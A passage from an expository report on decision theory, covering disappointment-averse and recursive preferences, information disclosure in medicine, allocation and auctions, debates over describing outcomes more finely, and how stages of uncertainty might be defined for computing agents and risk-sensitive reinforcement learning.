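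In a simple example of suspense, a reader thinks a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and their enjoyment of each chapter is the square root of the variance of their next belief. If the last chapter must reveal the truth, the variances add up to 0.25 on average, however the author spreads the clues. Revealing everything in one chapter gives a total enjoyment of √0.25 = 0.5, while two chapters with equal variance give 2 × √0.125, or about 0.71. The first of these chapters must move the reader's belief in guilt to about 85% or 15%, and the second overturns the more likely answer about 15% of the time.

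With more chapters, the same principle makes plot twists rarer but more dramatic as the book goes on, a pattern Ely and colleagues describe in an excerpt quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015). The disappointment-averse agent would pay to avoid such a book if its own money depended on the ending. It values an even chance of winning 1 at 0.33 when the outcome is revealed all at once and at 0.30 when it is revealed over the two chapters.

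### A doctor and a reluctant patient

Chen (2024), in *Information Greenhouse*, studies a discloser whose interests differ from the receiver's. A patient who may be ill must decide whether to take a test that reveals the truth and then, if ill, whether to accept treatment. The doctor wants only to maximise the patient's chance of ending up healthy, and controls what the patient learns about the prognosis without treatment.

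Before the test, the patient values the future through a concave function, as Kreps and Porteus's agent with a preference for late resolution does. Bad news about the prognosis makes treatment more attractive, but the prospect of hearing it may put the patient off the test. Chen finds that the best policy depends on what extreme pessimism would do:

- If it would frighten the patient into taking the test, the doctor should give warnings beforehand. The same pessimism then leads the patient to accept treatment.
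- If it would make the patient avoid the test, the doctor may do best to promise comforting information after a bad result. This information sometimes makes a poor prognosis look good, but never the reverse.

The promise of comfort works only if the patient believes it. But once the patient has taken the test, the doctor would rather give a warning, because that would do more to encourage treatment. The patient can also limit the doctor's influence by refusing the consultation. When the model allows this, no disclosure policy can persuade a sufficiently optimistic patient to come in and take the test.

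### Sharing out rooms

Whenever institutions allocate goods by lottery, they also choose what people learn and when. Dillenberger and Segal (2021), in *Allocation Mechanisms Without Reduction*, consider a large group of people who each receive one of two types of good, such as dormitory rooms that face east or west. People learn which type they prefer only after the first stage of the procedure.

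Suppose 90% of the rooms face east and each student has an 80% chance of preferring east. About 10% of the students must then end up disappointed. The university could use any of three procedures:

- **Random top cycle:** it assigns rooms at random, and students trade once they know their preferences. A student with a west room is certain to be satisfied, because plenty of others will want to trade for it.
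- **Random serial dictatorship:** it puts students in a random queue, and they choose in order. The west rooms run out halfway through.
- **Priority groups:** it assigns rooms at random and also gives a random sixth of the students first priority in trading. In this example, the others can trade an unwanted east room a third of the time.

Every student has a 90% chance of satisfaction under each procedure, so students who accept reduction are indifferent between them. The table also gives the values for two recursive agents, one disappointment-averse and the other following a rank-dependent rule. The rank-dependent agent values a second-stage ticket at its chance of success. If the worse ticket has probability s, the agent gives it a weight of 2s − 3s² + 2s³. This rule gives extra weight to unlikely tickets, whether good or bad.

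| Procedure | Certain of satisfaction after stage one | Chance for the rest | Rank-dependent agent | Disappointment-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random top cycle | 10% | 88.9% | 0.908 | 0.811 |
| Priority groups | 25% | 86.7% | 0.913 | 0.798 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 50% | 80% | 0.900 | 0.778 |

Priority groups are best for the rank-dependent agent. Serial dictatorship spreads the interim chances furthest apart, and the top cycle spreads them least. Dillenberger and Segal show that an agent that always dislikes this spread prefers the top cycle, while one that always likes it prefers serial dictatorship. Some version of priority groups is better than both if the agent prefers slightly more spread than the top cycle gives and slightly less than serial dictatorship gives.

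When students learn their own tastes also matters. If they know their preferences from the start, those who want a west room have a 50% chance of getting one under either of the older procedures. Serial dictatorship now settles everything in the first stage, so the disappointment-averse agent values it at 0.333 and the top cycle at 0.323, which reverses the agent's earlier ranking.

Dillenberger and Segal add that a person who submits preferences to an algorithm and hears only the final result will probably not see the process as a compound lottery. A university could therefore remove the differences by withholding the intermediate results. It would need to know its students' attitudes to risk to decide whether that was an improvement.

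### Auctions

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1989 that different auction formats can lead to different bids when bidders do not maximise expected utility. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a Dutch auction, the seller lowers the price until someone claims the object. An expected-utility bidder chooses the same price in both, because learning that nobody has claimed the object yet multiplies the chance of winning at each remaining price by the same factor. The Allais numbers give an example in which the chosen prices differ.

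Suppose the disappointment-averse recursive agent values the object at 10,000 and is choosing between a price of 7,000 and a price of 6,000. A rival has a 75% chance of claiming the object at a price above 7,000 and a 5% chance of claiming it at a price between 6,000 and 7,000.

1. In the sealed-bid auction, a bid of 7000 gives a 25% chance of gaining 3000, and a bid of 6000 gives a 20% chance of gaining 4000. The agent bids 6000, because it values the gambles at 429 and 444.
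2. In the Dutch auction, the agent watches the price fall. If it reaches 7000, the agent can gain 3000 for sure or wait for an 80% chance of gaining 4000. It claims the object at 7000, as it planned to from the start.

If rivals behave the same way in both formats, the seller earns more from this bidder by revealing the news as the auction proceeds. The bidder would do better to leave instructions with a representative and stay away, which turns the Dutch auction back into a sealed bid. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) cites 2022 work by Gershkov, Moldovanu, Strack and Zhang on the seller's best auction when bidders don't maximize expected utility, including some with rank-dependent preferences.

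### What the agent can do about it

The simplest defence is to delay learning the first result. If it comes in an envelope, the agent can leave it sealed until the second result arrives, and the gamble is worth 444 again. This takes no willpower, because the agent prefers to wait at every point before opening the envelope. But the defence fails if the discloser can announce the result in public. The recursive agent can't hear the announcement and then ignore it, as the judge can, because hearing it creates the extra stage.

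The agent can also negotiate the schedule along with the gamble. If it can fall back on the sure 400, it would pay up to 44 for a guarantee of a single announcement. If several organisations can run the gamble, competition should bring that price down to what it costs them to keep quiet. But if the agent already holds the gamble and has no alternative, a discloser that can threaten an unlimited series of announcements could charge it almost 444 for silence.

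A guarantee also has to be credible. Suppose the discloser promises a single announcement, but the agent thinks the discloser may reveal the first draw anyway. An agent that folds back still prefers the gamble to the 400 if it thinks the discloser is at least 43% likely to keep the promise. A discloser with a moderately good reputation could therefore lure the agent into the gamble and then break the promise.

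*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) studies a principal who uses information to influence both when an agent acts and what it does. In this model, the principal can achieve the best outcome without commitment by giving informative recommendations along the way. That solution would have a drawback with an agent that dislikes partial news, because each informative recommendation adds a stage to the resolution of uncertainty.

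The discloser must also know the agent's preferences. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes the sender knows the receiver's preferences, and examines what happens when the sender knows them only approximately. Here, if the discloser got the sign of β wrong, its schedule would have the opposite of the intended effect.

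## Is it rational to care how uncertainty was resolved?

A discloser can steer the recursive agent because the agent cares how it learns a result as well as what the result is. One defence of this preference is that the path to a prize is part of what the agent gets. If "won after a tense wait" and "won at once" are different outcomes, then two trees with equal odds of the same prizes are different lotteries, and an agent can value them differently without violating reduction or any other axiom.

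### The mother's coin as part of the outcome

Call the two children of Machina's mother Abigail and Benjamin. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the gift" and "Benjamin gets the gift", her preference for tossing a coin violates independence. The defence redescribes her problem:

1. Each outcome now includes how the child came to get the gift. "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her" and "Abigail gets it because she won a fair toss" are different outcomes.
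2. Suppose the mother values a gift that follows a fair toss at 1.2 and any other gift at 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.2, so an expected-utility agent would prefer it too.
3. If Abigail wins, giving her the gift is worth 1.2. Tossing again would mean ignoring a fair result, so whoever got the gift then would get it unfairly, and that is worth 1. The mother keeps to her plan.
4. Hammond's argument requires her to choose as she would if she had never tossed a coin, but only when the same outcomes lie ahead. Here they differ, so his theorem does not condemn her.

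Machina's method, as Lotito sets it out, does not redescribe the outcomes, but lets branches that can no longer occur affect later choices. The mother acts the same way under either description, but she gives up consequentialism under Machina's and keeps it under the richer one.

### Disappointment as part of the outcome

Redescription also works for the disappointment-averse agent, but the outcomes have to include the disappointment itself. If they recorded only the number of draws, the agent would still violate independence among Allais's four lotteries, which need at most one draw each.

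When β = 1, the agent values a lottery at its average payout minus its average disappointment. The table therefore lists each losing outcome minus the amount by which it falls short of what the agent held, and the sure 3000 is unchanged.

| Lottery | Outcomes after subtracting disappointment | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4000 | 4000 (80%), −2667 (20%) | 2667 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 3000 (25%), −429 (75%) | 429 |
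| 20% chance of 4000, one draw | 4000 (20%), −444 (80%) | 444 |
| 20% chance of 4000, two draws | 4000 (20%), −2667 (5%), −381 (75%) | 381 |

This is now an expected-utility agent that cares about money and disappointment. It makes Allais's choices, and it has a reason to pay for a single draw because two draws carry a 5% risk of a painful near miss. Paying a fee of 50 to avoid that near miss no longer leaves it worse off in every case.

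### Which differences may count?

One objection is that any preferences can be made to look rational by describing the outcomes more finely. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows this for transitivity, the axiom that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying home because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. Treating cowardly and non-cowardly ways of staying home as different outcomes removes the cycle.

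Filipović's investor, Herb, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, purely because of odd feelings about which companies are being compared. Splitting "Fiat" into two options, depending on the alternative, removes this cycle as well. The naive agent who paid a trader 310 for 3000 it already had could use the same excuse and claim to prefer "3000 after changing my mind twice" to "3000 without trading". If this excuse were always allowed, nobody could be dynamically inconsistent. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's warning that a theory defended this way becomes "irrefutable and meaningless".

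Theorists have therefore proposed limits on what can distinguish one outcome from another. Faria reports that Allais allowed outcomes to differ only in money, which would rule out both the mother's fairness and the agent's disappointment. Machina suggested in 1981 that they may differ in anything physically observable, which would admit the coin and the second draw but not the tension of waiting. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice qualifies if staying home really would be cowardly. A fair toss and disappointment plausibly qualify too, but an extra draw that nobody notices does not.

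Broome's rule implies that rationality sometimes requires indifference, and he accepts this. It conflicts with the view of many decision theorists, who follow David Hume in judging only whether preferences are consistent with each other, never whether a preference is reasonable in itself.

Filipović objects that the rule is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't decide whether that feeling makes "home" a different outcome unless we already know whether it is rational to care about the feeling. Filipović concludes that theorists should stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

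The tense wait raises the same difficulty. Broome's rule permits a preference about the wait if that preference is rational, but whether it is rational is the point in dispute. The rule still excludes some excuses, because an agent must name something about the wait that is worth avoiding.

### Lotteries that cannot happen

Fairness and certainty are unusual things to include in the description of an outcome, because they depend on what else might have happened. Faria follows the philosopher Lara Buchak in calling them global properties. A million pounds is certain only if every other possible result is also a million pounds, so you can't tell from one result alone whether it was certain.

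Broome replies that feelings about what might have been, such as relief or regret, occur within a single outcome, so they can belong to it. Fairness need not be felt, but he argues that an outcome can also include facts about what would have happened, just as a ship that sank without ever burning was still flammable. Faria notes that Broome later decided that outcomes should not include the kind of fairness in the mother example.

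Describing outcomes more finely also conflicts with the theorems that derive expected utility, which assume that the agent can rank every lottery one could write down. Leonard Savage's version, for choice without given probabilities, assumes that any outcome can occur in any state of the world. Many of these combinations become impossible once an outcome's description includes its history. For example, no lottery can give a 90% chance of "Abigail wins a fair toss", because a fair toss gives Benjamin the same chance of winning.

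The disappointment table gives another case. A 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble for 4000, with its possible loss of 2667, and otherwise plain nothing averages 667. A 25% chance of 3000 and otherwise plain nothing averages 750, so it ranks higher, as independence requires given the agent's choice of the sure 3000. But no single draw could produce the first mixture, because one in sixteen of the players who win nothing would be disappointed and the rest would not. Independence over the richer outcomes therefore doesn't constrain Allais's second choice.

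Faria reports that Broome accepts the problem but does not think it is serious. The assumption that every combination can be ranked helps prove the expected-utility formula but does not follow from it, so the formula could be true even if the assumption is false. Broome expects that someone could prove the formula another way, but he offers no proof.

Faria adds that if the agent must rank every combination, it must rank Allais's original options without a bonus for certainty, and the paradox returns. This objection is weaker, because someone who likes certainty only for the calm it brings has no reason to favour a certain million that brings no calm. They need not repeat Allais's choices in that imaginary case.

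### Has the agent given anything up?

If the agent satisfies independence over richer outcomes, one could say that it never departed from expected utility. A critic of Garrabrant argues this about the couple whose preferences follow a geometric mean. The couple would choose Boston if California were impossible, but Atlanta if a likely job in California fell through. The critic replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary utility function that depends on whether the job offer comes.

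That fact cannot explain the couple's behaviour. They have no offer whether California was never possible or the job fell through, yet they choose Boston in the first case and Atlanta in the second. To explain this, their utilities would have to depend on how likely the offer had been. With the numbers used earlier, they switch from Boston to Atlanta once the offer's probability exceeds one in twelve. "Boston after losing a 5% chance of California" and "Boston after losing an 80% chance" must then be different outcomes, with different utilities relative to Atlanta.

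A utility function over such outcomes does exist, and the couple then obeys independence. But even if we know what they would do after losing a 5% chance, we can no longer use independence to infer anything about what they would do after losing an 80% chance. The geometric mean predicts both choices from each partner's utility for each city.

Faria makes a similar complaint about putting certainty into outcomes. Two people could have the same utility function and still choose differently, only because one of them describes the options more finely. These people differ in their values, so Faria thinks the difference belongs in the part of the model that represents values.

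The agent has therefore given up choosing solely by prizes and their final probabilities. Calling it an expected-utility agent does not change how it chooses.

### Chances as goods in themselves

The mother's bonus of 0.2 for a fair toss was arbitrary. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson propose a reason for such a bonus. They hold that a chance of getting something good is valuable in itself, apart from what it leads to, and that chances have diminishing returns, so a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. By a chance they mean an objective probability, not a degree of belief.

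Suppose the value of a chance is its square root. Giving each of the two children a chance of 0.5 is then worth 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, while giving one child a chance of 1 is worth 1. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against utilitarianism.

The proposal explains why the mother should not toss again. A policy of tossing again only when Abigail wins would give Benjamin a 75% chance overall and Abigail 25%, which is worth 1.37, compared with 1.41 for equal chances. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a compatible reason, that Abigail has a right to the gift once she has won it.

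It also explains why the mother may refuse free information. If she learns how the coin landed before deciding which child is heads, the toss can no longer give both children a chance. She has nothing against the information itself.

The case is harder with a third child, Carol. Suppose the mother can either give the gift to Carol or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin, in which case the winner gets only 95% of the benefit. Before the toss, tossing the coin is worth 1.34 and giving the gift to Carol is worth 1. After the toss, the winner would get 0.95 and Carol would get 1, and the mother can no longer give anyone a chance. If she considers only what can still happen, she will give the gift to Carol, and if she foresees this, she will not toss the coin.

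Bradley and Stefánsson answer that both children, including the loser, have benefited from having had a chance, and that overruling the coin would destroy this benefit. The mother therefore has a reason to follow the coin even after it lands, and she can foresee that she will. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this mixture of foresight and resolve "wise choice".

Once the coin has landed, Benjamin's 50% chance is in the past, so it is not clear that she could still destroy the benefit. One could reply that a toss she was ready to overrule never gave him a real chance. But then the benefit depends on her disposition before the toss, and she still needs a reason to act on it afterwards. Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure.

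### Why Ellsberg and Allais come out differently

Bradley and Stefánsson vary their defence of departures from expected utility according to whether the agent's reason for its first preference still applies after some uncertainty is resolved.

| Choice | What the agent wants | After the first news | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond's | Equal chances for different people | The chances already given still count | Consequentialism |
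| Ellsberg's | A known chance of winning | The known chance may have become unknown | Reduction |
| Allais's | No remaining risk, or no later regret | A sure prize still removes both | Reduction |

Ellsberg's case can use the earlier urn, with 30 red balls and 60 others that are here black or green. The chance of drawing red is known to be one third, while the chance of drawing black is somewhere between zero and two thirds. If increases in the chance of winning have diminishing returns, red is the better bet, because a known one-third chance is worth more than an even prospect of a zero or two-thirds chance (0.58 against 0.41 if value is the square root of the chance).

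Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is green before it chooses. If the ball is not green, red's chance lies anywhere from one third to one, and black's still lies between zero and two thirds. Red's chance was known before, but now neither is, and the agent gains nothing from having known it. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore see no reason for the agent to keep its earlier ranking. It should foresee the change and plan accordingly. This violates reduction, because a plan in which the agent learns something before choosing is not equivalent to a bet in which it doesn't.

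In Allais's case, someone may choose the sure prize to eliminate risk, or to avoid regretting a gamble. In the tree used earlier, once the 25% draw has succeeded, taking the sure 3000 achieves both aims, regardless of what else could have happened. So an agent with these motives should plan, as the recursive agent does, to take the 3000 in the tree, even if it prefers a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000 when a single draw settles everything.

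Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone who dislikes risk or regret in this way should prefer to choose after the first draw instead of before it. The disappointment-averse agent, however, would pay up to 16 to avoid hearing the result of that draw. Their argument gives the agent a reason to violate reduction, but not to avoid learning the result.

The fairness case supports recursive preferences even less. It is the most intuitive example of why how uncertainty was resolved might matter, but it supports counting past chances, which a recursive agent ignores unless the description of the outcomes includes them.

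### Is plan reduction a requirement of rationality?

Faria considers the question for Kreps and Porteus's model. In her example, Anna is on holiday and has parked her car without checking the price. The price will not change, and she can find out now or later. She prefers to wait, because until she finds out she can hope that it is low. A model based only on final payments and their odds treats the two options as the same.

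Anna violates plan reduction, McClennen's name for the rule that a plan is exactly as good as the lottery it leads to. McClennen derived it from two simpler conditions:

- **Simple reduction:** if the agent makes only one choice, at the start, each plan is as good as its final odds.
- **Agreement of tree and table:** the agent judges plans the same way when a table lists their results as when a tree shows the order of events.

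Faria shows that the Kreps–Porteus agent satisfies dynamic consistency and separability because it folds back, but violates the agreement of tree and table. She thinks it satisfies simple reduction because the model adjusts values only just before a later choice. But the convex agent described earlier violates simple reduction even though it chooses only once. It values a toss today at 50 and a toss tomorrow with the same odds at 25.

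Her case for tolerating the violation does not depend on which condition fails. She thinks plan reduction is attractive mainly because it keeps models simple, and that does not oblige a rational agent to follow it. A theory that sets no standards for desires cannot consistently count it as irrational to enjoy gambling, dislike it, or want to stay hopeful for longer. Such desires make most sense when people decide for themselves and have to live through the wait.

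Faria would keep plan reduction for a social planner who decides for others, since a preference for one form of gamble over another is personal. She would also keep it for trivial decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. She concludes that decision theorists should use different models in different contexts.

The argument shows that plan reduction does not bind every rational agent, but its proposed limits are less convincing. Someone who does not care about the process satisfies plan reduction anyway, so the umbrella example shows only that a simple model is sometimes good enough. Diamond's example concerns a person who decides on behalf of others, yet the process seems to matter most there. The planner should set aside a personal taste for gambles, but not other people's claims to a fair chance.

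The argument also applies only to people who care about the process. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, aversion to compound lotteries almost vanished after a lesson in multiplying probabilities. The subjects had apparently disliked these lotteries because they couldn't work out the odds, not because they wanted fewer stages for their own sake.

### If only final outcomes matter

The opposing view starts from the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* attributes this assumption to philosophy and decision theory generally. It still allows a person to care about how uncertainty was resolved, because that might be one of the consequences. To rule this out, one must also hold that consequences consist only of final prizes.

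The best argument for that narrower view is that an agent that wants only money should value a gamble only as a means of getting it. If such an agent pays 50 to have two draws run as one, it ends up with less money than it would otherwise have had, whatever the draws bring. It cannot defend the fee by pointing to its preference for one draw, because the question is whether that preference serves any of its aims.

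The fee is a waste unless the agent minds the near miss. If it does, the fee serves a second aim, which is to avoid disappointment. But then disappointment is part of the outcome, and the agent obeys independence over outcomes that include it, so its preferences fit a richer form of expected utility.

Bradley and Stefánsson's view could avoid this problem, since a chance could be worth having even if nobody feels anything about it. This is persuasive for Abigail and Benjamin, who each have a claim to an equal chance, but less so for a lone gambler, whose overall chance of 4000 is 20% under either schedule. To justify the fee, chances would have to be valuable at each moment, so that holding a 20% chance until the end is better than a one-in-four chance of holding an 80% chance. It is hard to see why this would be true for a gambler who feels neither hope nor dread while waiting.

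## What counts as a stage for a computing or learning agent?

A computer program's stages are not obvious, whereas a person who dreads a near miss can usually say when the wait began and ended. The program runs on a clock, receives data, acts, calculates and may undergo further training, and each of these activities divides the same events differently. Segal, Dillenberger and their successors take the stages as given, and no published work appears to settle how to draw them for an artificial agent. The gamble below and the later arguments about reasoning, copies and looking are this report's own applications of Segal's axioms.

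### Five ways to divide one gamble

Suppose a program holds a ticket that pays 4000 if two fair coin tosses both land heads and a later draw with an 80% chance succeeds. This is the Allais gamble, with the 25% draw split into two tosses. A server makes the tosses and the draw one second apart. It sends one message after the second toss and another after the draw. A background routine stores the messages, and the program later reads the first toss in one pass and everything else in a second pass. The program has nothing to decide until it has read the whole record. Its developers retrain it overnight.

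The program is disappointment-averse with β = 1 and folds back.

| What counts as a stage | How the gamble divides | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A one-second clock step | Toss, toss, draw | 296 |
| The arrival of a message | Both tosses, then the draw | 381 |
| A point where the program can act | Everything together | 444 |
| A step of its own computation | First toss, then the rest | 333 |
| A training update | Everything together | 444 |

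If someone offers 350 for the ticket, the program sells under the clock and computation rules and keeps the ticket under the others.

Clock steps are a poor choice of stage. Steps in which nothing happens don't affect the ticket's value, because the certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount. But slowing the clock to one step every five seconds can raise that value from 296 to 444, even though the program's prizes, odds and messages are the same. Computation steps have the same problem. Two programs that receive identical messages would value the ticket differently because they read the record in different orders.

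Points of action are a more promising way to define stages, since dynamic consistency concerns only later choices. If the program has no choice to make between the tosses and the draw, it has no plan to abandon, and it can treat them as one stage without contradicting itself. But if it gains the right to throw the ticket away after the second toss, the new choice point splits the stage and lowers the value to 381, even though the program would never benefit from using that right. The program would therefore pay up to 63 to remove the option. If messages define the stages instead, an extra option never lowers the value.

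If training updates marked the boundaries between stages, all the gambles between two updates would share a stage, so good luck in one could offset bad luck in another. But an update may change how the program values lotteries. Folding back uses the certainty equivalents that the program will have later, so it would have to predict its preferences after retraining.

Counting a stage each time information arrives fits the existing models best. Dillenberger describes an increase in the number of stages as the agent updating its information more often. Skiadas (2008), in *Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Risk Aversion*, likewise describes recursive utility as working backward on an information tree, whose nodes are the possible histories up to each date. But a program's designer must still decide what counts as one piece of information, because a message arrives as a series of packets and each packet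 as a series of bits.

### Reasoning, copies and looking

A program can also learn by calculating, without receiving anything. Suppose the ticket pays 4000 if a long calculation ends in the digit 0 or 1, and the program gives this a 20% chance. Halfway through, an intermediate result will either rule out a win or raise its chance to 80%. If only messages from outside count as stages, the calculation has none. If every change in the program's probabilities counts, it has two, and the program would pay up to 63 to run the calculation in a sealed routine that reports only the final digit.

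The usual models cannot be used to choose between these answers, because their agents already know the result of every calculation and so have no uncertainty about the digit. A program without that knowledge also has trouble folding back, because it would have to list the conclusions it might reach at each point, with their probabilities, and working out that list could settle the question.

A program that runs parallel copies can be exploited even when all its information comes from outside. In the ice-cream vendor example, the day's profit was worth 35 if the weather was resolved first, 30 if the crowd was, and 36 if both were resolved together. Suppose one copy of a program watches the weather while another watches the crowd, and they pool their results in the evening. In the morning both copies have the same information and the same attitude to risk, but the weather copy values the profit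 at 35 and the crowd copy values it at 30. If each can trade on the program's account, someone could buy the profit from the crowd copy for 31 and sell it back to the weather copy for 34, leaving the program with a certain loss of 3.

Each copy is consistent by itself, but the two learn things in different orders, and folding back requires a single order of events. The designer can prevent the loss by making both copies use one tree, such as the tree of the evening meeting, where everything resolves at once and the profit is worth 36. But then that tree defines the stages, rather than either copy's own sequence of observations.

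If a program can choose when to read its messages, the number of stages depends on its preferences. A program that prefers to have all uncertainty resolved at once can leave its messages unread until the last one arrives, like the agent with the sealed envelope. Its preference for fewer stages then shows only when it needs the news or cannot avoid it.

A program that prefers gradual news has an incentive to arrange how it learns results, because doing so could make almost any risky prospect seem nearly as good as its best outcome. With β = −0.5, it values an even chance of winning 1 at 0.67. If a routine that already knows the result reveals it through a sequence of hints that look like 101 fair coin tosses, with the majority deciding the result, the program values the same chance at 0.9997.

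### When the steps become very short

Much uncertainty does not divide naturally into stages. A share price moves all day, and a program that monitors it must choose how often to update. Suppose the day is divided into n equal steps, and in each step the value of a position independently rises or falls by 100/√n with equal probability. The average gain over the day is zero and the standard deviation is 100, whatever n is.

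The disappointment-averse program would pay a third of each step's movement to avoid that step, which adds up to n × 100/(3√n), or about 33√n, over the day. The comparison is a smooth agent with an exponential utility function and an absolute risk aversion of 0.01.

| Steps in the day | Disappointment-averse program would pay | Exponential agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43 |
| 100 | 333 | 49.9 |
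| 10,000 | 3333 | 50.0 |

With 10,000 steps, the disappointment-averse program would pay 3333 to get rid of a position that almost never gains or loses more than 400. The program's loss per step shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps, while the exponential agent's shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, so the exponential agent's total loss approaches a limit. In Dillenberger's coin series, where the prizes are bounded, the same effect pushes the value towards the worst prize.

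Economists call the disappointment-averse attitude first-order risk aversion. The risk premium for a small gamble is proportional to its standard deviation. Under the more usual second-order risk aversion, the premium is proportional to the variance, which shrinks much faster as the gamble gets smaller.

Sudden risks, such as a machine breaking down, do not cause this collapse, because they work like the row of hurdles described earlier. As the steps shrink, the disappointment-averse program behaves as if the danger at each moment were 1 + β times as great.

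### What survives in continuous time

Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, worked out what recursive preferences become when news flows continuously. They required the certainty equivalent to be smooth near sure outcomes, which appears to exclude mainly first-order risk aversion. The value V of the agent's future then follows

dVₜ = −[f(cₜ, Vₜ) + ½A(Vₜ)σₜ²]dt + σₜdBₜ.

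Here f combines the agent's current consumption cₜ with its attitude to time. B is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and σₜ measures how strongly B's movements change V. Only the function A depends on the agent's attitude to risk. For an expected-utility certainty equivalent with utility function h, A is h″/h′, the negative of absolute risk aversion. The exponential agent has A = −0.01, and with σ = 100 the formula gives the loss of 50 in the table.

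Two agents with the same f and A make the same choices in this setting, even if one has smooth preferences that violate independence and the other uses expected utility at each instant. They agree because each instant brings only a tiny risk around a known value, so they never have to compare the large gambles on which they would disagree. Duffie and Epstein show this for Machina's smooth preferences and for sufficiently smooth preferences with betweenness. Like Kreps and Porteus's agent, these agents need not satisfy expected utility over whole consumption plans.

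Duffie and Epstein derived the equation informally and then adopted it as a definition. In *Stochastic differential utility as the continuous-time limit of recursive utility*, Kraft and Seifried (2014) proved that the step-by-step values of Kreps–Porteus agents converge to its solution as the steps shrink.

Ambiguity aversion can disappear in the same limit. Skiadas (2013), in *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*, found that the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues becomes Kreps–Porteus utility, whether news arrives continuously or in jumps. A related family of models, which penalise departures from a reference probability, also reduces to Kreps–Porteus utility when news is continuous, but with jumps it does so only if the penalty is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Other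 penalties make the agent treat jumps and continuous risks differently.

### Adjusting attitudes to the step

Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, explain why ambiguity aversion vanishes as time steps shrink. Suppose an agent does not know the average growth rate of its wealth. Over a step lasting ε days, its uncertainty about expected growth is proportional to ε, and its adjustment for that uncertainty is roughly proportional to ε²/κ, where a lower κ means more aversion. A day has 1/ε steps, so the day's total adjustment is roughly proportional to ε/κ, which falls to zero as ε shrinks if κ is fixed. Hansen and Miao propose making κ proportional to ε, which keeps the total roughly constant.

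Ordinary risk needs no such adjustment, because the variance of continuous random movement is already proportional to the length of the step. In Hansen and Miao's example, the certainty equivalent is the same for every step length when relative risk aversion is constant. They concede that scaling κ looks ad hoc at first, but see little reason to keep κ fixed when the step length changes.

A similar repair for the disappointment-averse program divides β by √n. The amount the program would pay to be rid of the position then settles at 50 instead of growing without limit. But the program needs a β above one third to prefer 3000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4000. Once the day has more than nine steps, β is too small, and the program takes the gamble when it faces that choice within a single step. The repair makes the program's attitude to continuous risk sensible, but it removes the Allais choices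 that the theory was meant to explain.

Skiadas instead builds first-order risk aversion directly into continuous-time preferences, and notes that the smoothness assumption has no compelling justification in decision theory. One case of these preferences is mathematically equivalent to a continuous-time model of multiple priors by Zengjing Chen and Epstein. An engineer can therefore give an agent either attitude in continuous time, but cannot expect the same behaviour from shortening the steps with β fixed.

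Learning complicates the choice of attitude further, because the attitude may change with what the agent has seen. Marinacci and colleagues extend their result on monotone recursive preferences to this case. The link between valuing a whole plan at the start and valuing it step by step then becomes a set of conditions, one for each possible sequence of observations.

### Folding back risk in machine learning

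Some machine-learning researchers already build agents that evaluate risk stage by stage. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the program observes a state, acts, collects a reward and moves randomly to a new state. Standard methods maximise the average return (total reward) by dynamic programming, which is another name for folding back.

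In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński developed a risk-averse version, in which the program applies a measure of risk to the value of the next state at every step. Researchers call these measures nested. Like other agents that fold back, the program keeps to its plans.

A popular choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 90%. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) writes the nested objective as

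J = r₁ + CVaR(r₂ + CVaR(r₃ + …)),

where rₜ is the reward at step t. If CVaR covers 100% of outcomes, it is just the average and the objective becomes the standard one. As the share approaches zero, only the worst possible outcome counts. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) contrasts this objective with static CVaR, which a program applies once to the total return.

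The Allais tree shows the difference. The program uses the worst 90% of outcomes.

| Evaluation | Take the 3000 | Gamble on 4000 |
|---|---|---|
| After the 25% draw succeeds | 3000 | 3111 |
| At the start, static CVaR | 500 | 444 |
| At the start, iterated CVaR | 500 | 519 |

A program that recomputes static CVaR at each choice plans to take the 3000 but gambles when it reaches the choice, which is dynamic inconsistency in the opposite direction from Allais's. The iterated program plans to gamble and does so.

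The iterated program also values the gamble at 519 in two draws but only 444 in one, so it would give up some value to get the extra stage. It prefers the risky option when the choice stands alone but the safe one in a single draw, a pattern that negative certainty independence forbids. A long series of stages can still lower its valuation. It values an even chance of winning 1 at 0.44 when one toss decides the outcome, but at about 0.13 when the best of 101 tosses does.

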